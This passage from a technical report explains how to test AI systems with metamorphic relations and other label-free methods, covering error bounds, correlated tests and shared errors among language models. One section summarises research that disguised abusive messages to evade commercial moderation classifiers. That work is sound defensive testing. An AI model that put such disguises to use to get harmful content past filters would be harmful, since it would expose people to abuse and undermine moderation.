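false report rate = (inputs whose meaning changed + outputs the software misread) ÷ violations inspected

The false alarm rate in a random sample of reported violations estimates the rate among all of them. False alarms can also occur because the test software misreads a reply, which is easy to overlook. For example, if an assistant replies "you are not entitled unless you have worked for six months" and the software records "entitled", the error is in the test. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* counts all changed answers separately from those that also pass its automated check of meaning. It also compares that check with the majority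 view of human reviewers.

All three models that Cho and colleagues tested are several generations old, so the 18% is not a sound estimate for a current model. Current models probably violate fewer of these relations, since the strongest of the three violated the fewest. But false alarms could then make up a larger share of the violations. For example, 100 violations might consist of 62 real faults and 38 false alarms. If a better model made a third as many real mistakes and the tests produced the same number of false alarms, about 21 of 59 violations would be real, or 35%. A provider that updates its model therefore has to review a new sample of violations to estimate what share are real.

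### Content moderation

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested software that detects abuse, spam and pornography in text. They read 2,000 real messages to see how people disguise such content, and used their findings to write eleven relations. Each relation requires the software to flag the disguised version of a message if it flagged the original. Two reviewers rated 1,100 disguised messages and agreed they were still harmful, with an average score of 4.5 out of 5.

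The table shows the results for abusive messages in three commercial products.

| Product | Abusive messages | Flagged before any change | Highest violation rate for one relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,633 | 1,306 (80%) | 84% |
| Baidu | 1,515 | 985 (65%) | 38% |
| Huawei | 1,515 | 598 (39%) | 77% |

One of the eleven relations held for every product, so a tester who used only that relation would have found no faults.

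Wang and colleagues chose their source inputs only from messages that the software had flagged correctly. This was sensible, because they wanted to find new ways of evading it, but they needed labels to choose the inputs. Their choice also excluded the 917 abusive messages that Huawei's product had missed. The product would usually have passed the relation test on those messages, because it would have flagged neither the original nor the disguised version. Comparing its output with the labels was enough to reveal these misses.

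The researchers also retrained a model of their own on 300 disguised messages that had fooled it. Its violation rates fell from 12–81% to 0–6%, while its accuracy on the original test set barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. Retraining made the model much more robust to these disguises, but the fall in violations did not reflect better accuracy on ordinary messages or show how the model would handle disguises the researchers had not thought of.

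These figures describe the products as they were in 2023 or earlier. Cho and colleagues later added the eleven relations to their catalogue and tried one on language models, which violated it in 21% of tests.

### Obstacles and human poses

In one of the best-known tests of a driving system, researchers in 2018 examined the part of Baidu's Apollo software that detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and returns a cloud of points. Apollo is supposed to ignore points outside the drivable area, so the researchers added a few random points there, as dust or sensor noise might, and checked whether Apollo still detected every obstacle it had previously found on the road.

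They used 1,000 recorded scenes for each number of added points:

| Points added | Scenes in which Apollo detected fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A scene normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1% of the scene's points. In one scene, ten extra points made a pedestrian disappear from Apollo's output. After the researchers reported the fault, Baidu's engineers confirmed it and suggested further training on altered data.

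For convenience, the researchers compared only the number of obstacles Apollo detected in each version of a scene. If Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian but reported a non-existent car instead, the number stayed the same and the test passed. The figures may therefore understate how often the original relation failed. They also exclude obstacles that Apollo missed in both versions.

Zhang, Towey and colleagues later extended the method to cameras in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023). They changed the brightness of parts of a driving scene and found that Apollo then detected obstacles inconsistently.

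Duran, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, compared relation tests with label-based tests of software that locates people's joints and facial features in images. They tested Google's MediaPipe Holistic on 835 film frames in which people had marked the correct positions by hand. Their relations covered changes such as blur, rotation and different colours. Mirroring an image, for instance, should also mirror the positions.

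When the researchers allowed only very small errors, both methods rejected almost every image. When they allowed larger errors, the relation tests rejected many more images than the comparison with labels did. Each method also found failures that the other missed.

However, the comparison favours relation tests. Each image was compared with its label once but underwent up to 122 relation tests, and a single violation was enough to reject it. If every relation test had an independent 2% chance of failing, about 91% of images given all 122 tests would fail at least one (1 − 0.98¹²² ≈ 0.91). Duran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes were unsuitable for these images and made the error rates artificially high, and also report results for a smaller set. They did not review the violations to count false alarms.

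Some of the failures were clearly serious. All 835 film frames contained a person, but for 697 of them, at least one change caused the software to detect someone in either the original or the changed frame but not both.

### What makes a relation effective

The study by Cho and colleagues shows that the results of relation tests depend heavily on which relation is used. The table compares violation rates with the share of source outputs that differed from the label in the same tests.

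| Relation | Violation rate | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If A implies both B and C, then B and C do not contradict each other | Under 1% | 27% |
| Changing capital letters does not change the answer | 10% | 32% |
| Adding a word does not change the answer | 17% | 36% |
| Writing nouns and adjectives in capitals makes the sentiment stronger | 21% | 16% |
| Swapping the two things in a one-way relationship reverses the answer | 80% | 87% |

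The relation in the first row is valid but very weak because it allows two of the three possible answers. A model that never answered "contradiction" would always satisfy it. The relation in the last row is much stricter. If a model describes one person as another's parent, it has to answer "child" when the tester swaps the two names, so repeating its first answer is a violation. Cho and colleagues recommend the last three relations in the table because they produced many violations and few false alarms.

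A relation also works better if the follow-up input makes the system do something different, as with the reversed routes in the shortest-path experiment. With text, however, a larger change is more likely to alter the meaning. A tester can swap two names without much risk, but a heavily reworded question about benefits may have a different correct answer.

The result also depends on the system's task and the source inputs. When several answers are correct, as in the relationship task, both the relation tests and the labels become less reliable. To test different inputs, Duran and colleagues applied the same relations to 55,775 frames of sign-language interpreters in front of a plain background. In 66% of these frames, at least one change caused the software to detect the person in only one version, compared with 83% of the film frames. The sign-language frames typically failed only one relation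 in this way, while many of the film frames failed between five and thirty.

A violation rate measured on one system or dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another. A high rate also does not necessarily mean that the relation is good at finding faults. The system may be worse, the follow-up inputs may be harsher, or false alarms may be more frequent.

### How thorough is a set of relations?

When relation tests find no violations, the system may be free of the faults they target, or the tests may be too weak to find them. Several measures are meant to distinguish these two cases.

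Fu and colleagues measure whether each part of a program has faced enough different relations. The tester first lists what the source inputs should cover, such as every line of code or every category of input, and chooses a target number of relations, k. For each item on the list, the tester takes the source input that covers it and has the most relations:

thoroughness = average over all items of min(1, number of relations ÷ k)

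Suppose the credit-scoring provider wants to cover employed, self-employed, retired and student applicants, with k = 3. It tests one employed applicant with three relations, one self-employed applicant with two and one retired applicant with one, but no students. The result is:

(1 + ⅔ + ⅓ + 0) ÷ 4 = 50%

In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, tests with a higher score caught more of the planted faults. The gain from extra relations shrank quickly, and two or three per source input were usually enough. Those relations had to differ in what they required of the outputs, so three versions of "the answer stays the same" would count as one. Choosing inputs to cover every valid combination of input categories and expected results caught the most faults, but it took roughly five to ten times as many tests as covering every pair of input categories. Choosing inputs to cover every line of code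 caught the fewest faults.

In *Metamorphic Coverage*, Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2025) propose counting the code that at least one input in a relation test uses but the others do not. A low count suggests that a fault could affect both outputs alike. Unlike experiments with planted faults, the measure needs no extra runs. Testers can also calculate it before anyone has found a fault, whereas Ba and colleagues note that researchers usually judge a method by the number of faults it has found.

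Measures based on code are much less useful for neural networks. A network typically performs the same calculations on different numbers for every applicant, so two applications may run identical code even if the system treats them very differently. Measures based on categories of input work better, although the provider has to choose the categories and may leave out the one that matters.

A provider can also look for redundant relations by calculating, for each pair, what share of the inputs that violate one relation also violate the other. If every input that violates the first also violates the second, the first adds nothing on those inputs. Duran and colleagues found that these shares differed greatly between the film frames and the sign-language frames. Even different strengths of motion blur showed no clear pattern, so a provider should be cautious about dropping a relation just because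 it seemed redundant on one dataset.

None of these measures shows whether the relations can detect a particular kind of fault. The provider can check this by introducing that fault deliberately. For example, it could train a copy of its credit-scoring model on data that overstate the risk of self-employed applicants, then run its relation tests on the copy. The bank-account and income relations would probably miss the fault. A relation that changes an applicant from employed to self-employed might expose it, but only if the provider can justify how much the predicted risk should change.

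## What do the pass and failure rates prove about accuracy?

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 relation tests on its credit-scoring system and reports a violation rate of 4%. An assessor can use that figure to calculate a minimum for how often the system is wrong. The assessor can't calculate a maximum, and couldn't even if every test had passed.

### The minimum error rate

If a relation holds among the correct answers, outputs that violate it include at least one wrong answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this to answers that nobody can check individually, such as forecasts. A model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should have given it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure would have shown that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, but not which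 one.

Let v be the violation rate, and let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of source outputs and follow-up outputs that are wrong. Every violation involves at least one wrong output, so:

v ≤ e₁ + e₂

(e₁ + e₂) ÷ 2 ≥ v ÷ 2

The average error rate over both runs is at least half the violation rate, so it is at least 2% for this provider. If a relation compares three runs, as in the shortest-route example, the minimum is a third of the violation rate.

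When the outputs are numbers, the size of the discrepancy also sets a minimum for the error. In the earlier income example, the predicted risk rose from 8.1% to 9.4% when the applicant's income went up. If the true risk cannot rise with income, the errors in the two predictions add up to at least 1.3 percentage points, so one of them is off by at least 0.65 points.

Even very good systems make such errors. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Yet in about 180 of 200,000 random positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, so at least one rating in each pair was wrong by more than 0.25.

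The minimum counts only real violations, so the provider has to subtract false alarms first. The relation must also hold for the correct answers, and some useful relations do not. For example, a provider may require that predicted risk never rises with income, regardless of how often borrowers actually default. Discrimination law may require equal scores for a man and a woman even if one group defaults more often. When a system violates such a rule, both of the predictions being compared could still be accurate.

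The minimum also applies to the average error rate across both runs. If the follow-up inputs are full of typing errors, every wrong output might come from a follow-up, and the error rate on ordinary applications could be zero. The opposite can also happen. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) notes that an image classifier may get the original picture wrong and the altered one right. The average is most informative when both inputs are equally ordinary. If applicants list their bank accounts in random order, and reversing the order causes real violations in 4% of tests, the system is wrong for at least 2% of applicants like those tested.

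### Why no maximum follows

A system that gives every applicant the same answer, like the earlier one that always predicts "will repay", satisfies every relation that requires the answer to stay the same, no matter how often that answer is wrong. It also satisfies the income relation, because a constant score never rises.

A constant system is easy to spot, but the same problem arises with systems whose answers vary. Reversing every answer of a system that predicts "will repay" or "will default" does not change which answers match, so every relation that requires equal or different answers gives the same result. A system with 90% accuracy therefore has the same violation rate on these relations as its reversed copy, which has 10% accuracy. The income relation would usually distinguish the two because it restricts the direction in which an answer may change.

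For a system with two possible answers, the exact range is easy to calculate. If a valid relation requires equal answers because the correct answer stays the same, each violation contains exactly one wrong output, and each pass contains either none or two. So:

average error rate = v ÷ 2 + b

where b is the share of tests in which both outputs are wrong. Without labels, b could be anything from 0 to 1 − v. A violation rate of 4% is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 2% to 98%, and a violation rate of zero is compatible with any error rate at all.

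*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a related result for two models that judge the same statements. Each model is shown a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. Without labels or further assumptions, the share of such cases is the highest lower bound anyone can establish on the models' shared errors. If both models accept only the false statement, they are consistent but wrong, and no one can tell them from two correct models by their answers alone.

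The researchers then used labels to measure how much of the shared error the contradictions had revealed. For the models' written answers, contradictions revealed 71–98% of it, depending on the dataset, but much of that came from a tendency to answer "yes" to everything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30–78%. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal states, using both statements of each pair. These classifiers shared fewer errors overall, but on three of the four datasets contradictions revealed only 5–39% of those errors.

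Training for consistency can therefore reduce violations faster than it reduces errors. If a provider trains its system on the same relations it later uses for testing, a low violation rate shows that the training made the system more consistent. The minimum error rate inferred from those violations falls towards zero whether or not accuracy has improved.

### What labels showed about language models

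Experiments with labelled data show how far the minimum can be from the measured error rate. In the study by Cho and colleagues, 18% of relation tests ended in a violation, and reviewers judged about 60% of the violations they examined to be real faults. The minimum average error rate is therefore roughly:

0.18 × 0.60 ÷ 2 = 5.4%

About 37% of the source outputs were wrong according to the labels. The labels for the relationship task were less reliable, and in the other three tasks the error rate was 18–29%. A provider who had only the violation rate could not have known whether the error rate was 5.4% or several times as high.

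On the same figures, the source output has about a 37% chance of being wrong before the test. A pass lowers that chance only to 27 ÷ (53 + 27), or 34%. A violation raises it to 10 ÷ (11 + 10), or 48%, so even then an assessor should consider the output slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

These averages over relations, tasks and models make the result of a test look more informative about the source output than it was. The calculation can be repeated for each task:

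| Task | Source output wrong after a pass | Source output wrong after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 24% | 25% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 28% | 32% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 18% | 19% |
| Relationship between two things | 86% | 88% |

Within each task, answers differed from the label almost as often after a pass as after a violation, and rounding in the published figures may explain some of the remaining difference. The relationship task had both the most violations and the most answers that differed from the label, so in the combined figures a violation is partly a sign that the test came from that task. When the tasks are weighted by their number of tests, 31% of answers differed from the label after a pass and 40% after a violation, a smaller gap than in the simple averages.

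Outside the relationship task, the source output was usually right when the relation failed, so any real fault was usually in the answer to the altered text. These failures are therefore evidence about robustness to such alterations, not about accuracy on the original texts.

*LGMT* provides results for newer models on questions with more clear-cut answers. Its researchers took logic problems from three benchmarks, rewrote them in logically equivalent forms, and tested six models on 3,091 pairs. Only 5 of 360 audited violations were false alarms, or 1.4%. (A language model screened the rewritten problems first and people checked the 54 cases it flagged, so some false alarms may have gone unnoticed.)

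OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the company has since replaced, got 27% of the source problems wrong and violated the relation in 27% of pairs. Its source answer was wrong in 22% of the pairs that passed and 38% of the pairs that violated the relation. This is a larger shift than in any of Cho and colleagues' four tasks, although the figures again combine different benchmarks and relations.

Excluding false alarms, half of GPT-5.2's violation rate gives a minimum average error rate of about 13%. The labels imply that the actual average across both versions of the problems is roughly 30% or more. Much of the difference comes from the 16% of pairs in which the model got both versions wrong without violating the relation.

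The violation rate is also a poor way to compare versions of a system. The researchers gave DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, the same problems with different instructions:

| Instructions | Source answers right | Violation rate | Both answers wrong, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 62% | 21% | 29% |
| Reason in steps | 72% | 29% | 14% |
| Reason in steps, with worked examples | 82% | 20% | 10% |

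Asking the model to reason in steps made it more accurate but less consistent. Adding worked examples brought the violation rate back to roughly its starting level, with accuracy on the source problems 20 percentage points higher than at the start. A provider that preferred the lower violation rate would have chosen plain instructions over reasoning in steps, even though the model was less accurate with plain instructions.

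### What a run without violations proves

Suppose now that the provider finds no violations. It cannot conclude that the violation rate is zero, but it can calculate an upper limit. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small p:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 3,000 independent tests produce no violations, the provider can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%. The same calculation gives the earlier figure of 299 tests for a limit of 1%. A single violation in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

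The confidence level means that a system with a violation rate of 0.1% or more would pass all 3,000 tests at most about 5% of the time. The chance that this system's rate is below 0.1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests.

The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on which failure rates the assessor wants to tell apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests that try to make language models produce harmful outputs, and the same arithmetic applies to violations. A clean result in 520 tests is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is very weak evidence that the system has the lower of those two rates.

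### Many follow-ups from few applications

Relation tests made from the same application are not independent. An application far from the lender's cut-off may keep the same decision under every alteration, while one close to the cut-off may change decision under many of them. Follow-up inputs are easy to make, so a provider might alter each of 100 applications in 100 ways and report 10,000 relation tests. If all 10,000 passed, the rule above would put the violation rate below 0.03%, but only by treating the tests as independent.

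Statisticians describe this similarity with the intra-class correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for classifiers that read several texts by the same person, and defines it as the share of the total variation that lies between groups. Here, each group consists of the follow-ups from one application. With n tests in total and m follow-ups per application:

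effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the provider's 10,000 tests are equivalent to 10,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 198, independent tests. The table compares three ways to use 10,000 tests at that correlation.

| Applications | Follow-ups for each | Effective number of tests | Approximate limit on the violation rate if all tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
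| 1,000 | 10 | 1,818 | 0.17% |
| 100 | 100 | 198 | 1.5% |

More follow-ups cannot make up for too few applications. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives an upper limit of 1 ÷ ρ on the effective size of one group, where ρ is the correlation within the group. At a correlation of 0.5, one application with a million follow-ups is worth less than two independent tests.

Correlations can be much higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, has around 45 questions for each rule. Across 30 language models, the average correlation between results for the same rule was about 0.9, so the benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, correcting for this widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

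Running the same input again also adds little evidence. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings on the main benchmark. Repeated runs help a provider find out whether a particular violation happened by chance, but the provider should not count them as additional tests.

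If some tests fail, the provider can estimate the margin of error from its own results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that accounts for the correlation between results within each group. If every test passes, the results do not vary, so the provider cannot estimate this correlation from them. It could use the correlation from an earlier version of the system, but would have to argue that the new version behaves similarly.

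The provider can get a more cautious limit by counting an application as failed if any of its follow-ups causes a violation. If none of 100 independently chosen applications fails, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3% of applications would fail under the same procedure. The violation rate cannot be higher than that share. This limit is twice the 1.5% in the table, but it holds whatever the correlation, whereas the formula for the effective number of tests gives only an approximation when there are no violations.

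The applications may also be too similar, for example if they all came from one lender in one month. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines this problem for safety-critical software, where failures often come in clusters. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. Salako and Zhao show that assuming tests are independent can make an assessor overconfident, though not in every case. In some scenarios, a series of tests with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few, because an assessor would also expect an unbroken run of successes if the tests were strongly correlated.

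### Inputs as they will occur in use

The 3 ÷ n limit applies only to the kind of inputs the provider sampled. Reliability engineers call the pattern of inputs that a system will receive in use its operational profile. In the standard calculation that Salako and Zhao describe, test inputs occur at random according to that profile. Even with a perfect sample of applications from one country, a provider may learn little about the violation rate in another.

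Suppose 95% of a lender's applicants are employed and 5% are self-employed, and that the system's violation rate is 0.1% for the first group and 4% for the second. The rate in use is then:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.3%

A test set with equal numbers from both groups would give a rate of about 2%, and one without self-employed applicants would give 0.1%. Testing extra self-employed applicants is sensible, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 of them. The provider then has to weight the results by each group's share of real applications when it calculates the overall rate, and also report each group's rate.

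Relation tests have an advantage over the accuracy test here because the credit-scoring provider can draw source inputs from all applicants, not only accepted ones.

The choice of follow-up inputs is harder to justify. Different kinds of real applications occur with some natural frequency, but the tester decides how many follow-ups have a misspelled word and how many have a higher income, and the overall violation rate depends on that mix. In Cho and colleagues' study, the rate for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%, so a different selection of relations could have produced almost any average in that range. A provider can estimate how often typing errors occur in real applications and weight those tests accordingly. A change that never happens in practice, such as altering only an applicant's sex, has no such frequency, so its violation rate applies only to the test inputs.

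Deliberately searching for failures raises the rate further. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they searched for chess positions that caused large discrepancies instead of choosing positions at random. A provider should therefore keep the results of such searches separate from those of its random sample.

### Very low failure rates

In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not feasibly establish the failure rates that life-critical software, such as flight control, needs, which are on the order of one failure in a billion hours. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) similarly states that a claim of less than one fatal accident in a billion hours for automated vehicles requires several billion hours of testing. By the 3 ÷ n rule, three billion hours without a failure would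 be enough for 95% confidence. That is about 342,000 years for one vehicle, or 342 years for a fleet of a thousand running day and night.

Software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They calculated that if an assessor knows almost nothing else about a program, a period without failures gives only about an even chance that the program will run equally long again without failing. To be confident about a much longer period, the assessor needs other evidence, such as how the developers designed and checked the program. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support extremely low failure rates either.

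Most providers of credit-scoring systems do not need to prove anything so demanding, and relation tests make large samples practical. Three million independent tests without a violation would put the violation rate below one in a million. But Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini were writing about tests in which someone can recognise a failure. If a system wrongly refuses an applicant in both versions of her application, the provider of a relation test records a pass even though both decisions were wrong.

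## What other evidence can be had with few labels or none?

A relation test compares a system only with itself, so it misses any mistake the system makes in both runs. A provider can also compare its system with a different one, use the system's confidence scores, or have a language model grade the outputs. These methods can miss mistakes too, often because the checker makes the same ones. A few hundred expert labels can greatly reduce this problem if they cover a random sample.

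### Comparison with an independently built system

Testers still use Weyuker's method of comparing a program's outputs with those of a second program, which she called a pseudo-oracle. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020) calls the method back-to-back testing or differential testing. The second system may already exist, or a separate team may write it. If only one answer can be correct, any difference between the outputs means at least one system is wrong. If the outputs agree, the tester assumes both are right, which is safe only if the two systems rarely make the same mistake.

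In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

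Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

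Some pairs were much worse than this total suggests. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on every one of them. By chance, the two would have shared less than one failure. A tester who compared only these two programs could have missed all 323. (The comparison would still have caught cases where their wrong outputs differed, since each program had to produce 241 values per input.)

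About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson think these two mistakes happened because the programmers didn't understand numerical analysis and geometry well enough, not because of the specification. One of their hypotheses is that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same faults.

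*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which wrote programs in three languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Using different programming languages gave little protection. Among the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

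Taking the majority result from groups of three programs still helped, reducing average failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that caused more than half of all the individual failures. Voting could not remove mistakes that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed. A provider that used a language model to write its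 software should therefore not use the same model to write the pseudo-oracle.

### How often AI models err alike

The overlap between two systems depends on their error rates and on how strongly their errors are correlated. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation, Gorbett and colleagues give the share of cases in which both are wrong as:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two systems are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the value the researchers measured for models' written verdicts on false claims, both are wrong in about 3.3% of cases. When only two answers are possible, comparing the systems' answers then misses about a third of each system's errors instead of a tenth.

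A model from another developer is only a partial remedy. Gorbett and colleagues used one kind of classifier to read verdicts from the models' internal states and found a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But pairs from different families both accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, only slightly less often than pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another kind of classifier, the pairs from different families did slightly worse.

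Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Comparing more accurate models with each other may therefore expose a smaller share of their mistakes.

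Two models in the study, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. Different brand names are weak evidence that two systems are independent, so an assessor should ask for measurements of how much their errors overlap.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task close to the CV sorting that the AI Act treats as high-risk. For an average pair of models from different companies, the deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may explain some of this correlation. If a person rates a good candidate too low, every model that rates the candidate correctly deviates in the same direction.

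The same problem arises with legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but no one could tell which one without labels.

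Adding more models does not remove all shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Seventeen cases are few, but the result suggests that a provider cannot work out how often a whole panel will fail together from how often pairs do.

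For credit scoring, the second system should also have different training data. Two models trained on the same lender's accepted borrowers may both misjudge applicants the lender refused. Differences between the models' outputs are also harder to interpret, because one model may estimate an applicant's risk at 8% and the other at 11% without either being faulty.

### Accuracy estimated from the system's own confidence

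Many classifiers attach a probability to each prediction. If those probabilities are trustworthy, their average is an estimate of accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_M) ÷ M

M is the number of inputs, and each q is the system's estimated probability that its prediction for a given input is right. AESIA recommends this type of estimate for classifiers whose actual outcomes are unavailable.

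When a system chooses the most probable answer, q is simply the highest probability. A credit-scoring system with a cut-off needs the version in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022). If p is the predicted risk of default, q is p when the system predicts "will default" and 1 − p when it predicts "will repay". Suppose the cut-off is 30% and four applicants have predicted risks of 5%, 20%, 40% and 90%. The system predicts that the first two will repay and the others will default:

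(0.95 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.90) ÷ 4 ≈ 76%

The calculation works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Modern neural networks are often overconfident, so the provider first has to compare confidence with accuracy on labelled data. Suppose a benefits assistant has an average confidence of 95% on 500 labelled questions but answers only 80% of them correctly. The simplest correction is to subtract those 15 percentage points from the average confidence on new questions. If next month's average is 93%, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

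In another method, the provider finds the confidence level that 80% of the labelled answers exceed. The provider then uses the share of new answers that exceed the same level as the estimate.

Both corrections assume that the link between confidence and accuracy does not change. If parliament changes the rules on entitlement and the assistant keeps applying the old ones, its accuracy falls, but its confidence may stay the same, in which case the estimate would still be 78%.

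The credit-scoring provider has this difficulty from the start, because it can calibrate only on accepted applicants. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 refused applicants a 20% risk of default, and so predicts "will repay" for all of them. Its estimated accuracy is 80%. If the lender's staff had refused these people because of court judgments that the application file does not mention, half of them might have defaulted. The actual accuracy would then be 50%, and the system's outputs would not reveal the error.

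In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) measured the error of such estimates for image classifiers when the images change, including artificially degraded photographs and pictures of skin lesions from other institutions. They found that a single correction for all classes can leave a system overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so they calibrated each class separately. This reduced the average error of the estimates across four methods from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points. The best method's error fell from 4.5 to 2.9 points.

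These results are useful, but they depend on the kind of change. When the researchers tested a ten-class system on images from only its two rarest classes, the estimates were off by 27 points on average. Separate calibration reduced the average error to about 22 points. A provider that expects a different mix of cases in use, such as far more applicants in financial difficulty, should not rely on an average error measured under milder changes.

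### Accuracy estimated from agreement

The earlier formula for relation tests also applies to two systems that choose between the same two answers. Their average error rate is half their disagreement rate plus the share of cases in which both are wrong.

If two credit-scoring systems disagree on 18% of applicants, their average error rate is at least 9%. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, it is 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. But if both are also wrong about another 8% of applicants, their average error rate is 17%, while the disagreement rate is still 18%.

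Statisticians have developed methods that estimate each system's error rate from such patterns of agreement. As Gorbett and colleagues point out, these methods typically assume that errors are independent given the correct answer. That assumption is hard to defend for language models, given the measurements of shared errors.

Some developers ask a model the same question many times and treat the share of identical answers as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined this measure on difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Greater agreement went with greater accuracy, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

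The largest of these models was the most consistent, but no more accurate than the next one down. On 77% of the science results, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When Ding's participants told the smaller model to reason in steps, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The GPT-4.1 models are far behind current ones, so these rates are out of date. A provider would have to measure how agreement relates to accuracy for its own model and questions before using agreement as a measure of confidence.

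Even unanimous answers need interpretation. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the benchmark marked wrong. In two, the answer was correct but in a different format. In another, the models gave an energy per mole, while the benchmark's answer was the same quantity per gram. Reporting energy per mole is a common convention, but it may not suit the person who asked.

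Agreement is more useful for deciding what to review. If a caseworker can check only 200 answers a month, she will probably find more errors by checking answers on which models disagree. But the share of errors she finds there will not be the assistant's overall error rate, because she deliberately chose difficult cases.

### Logical checks on forecasts

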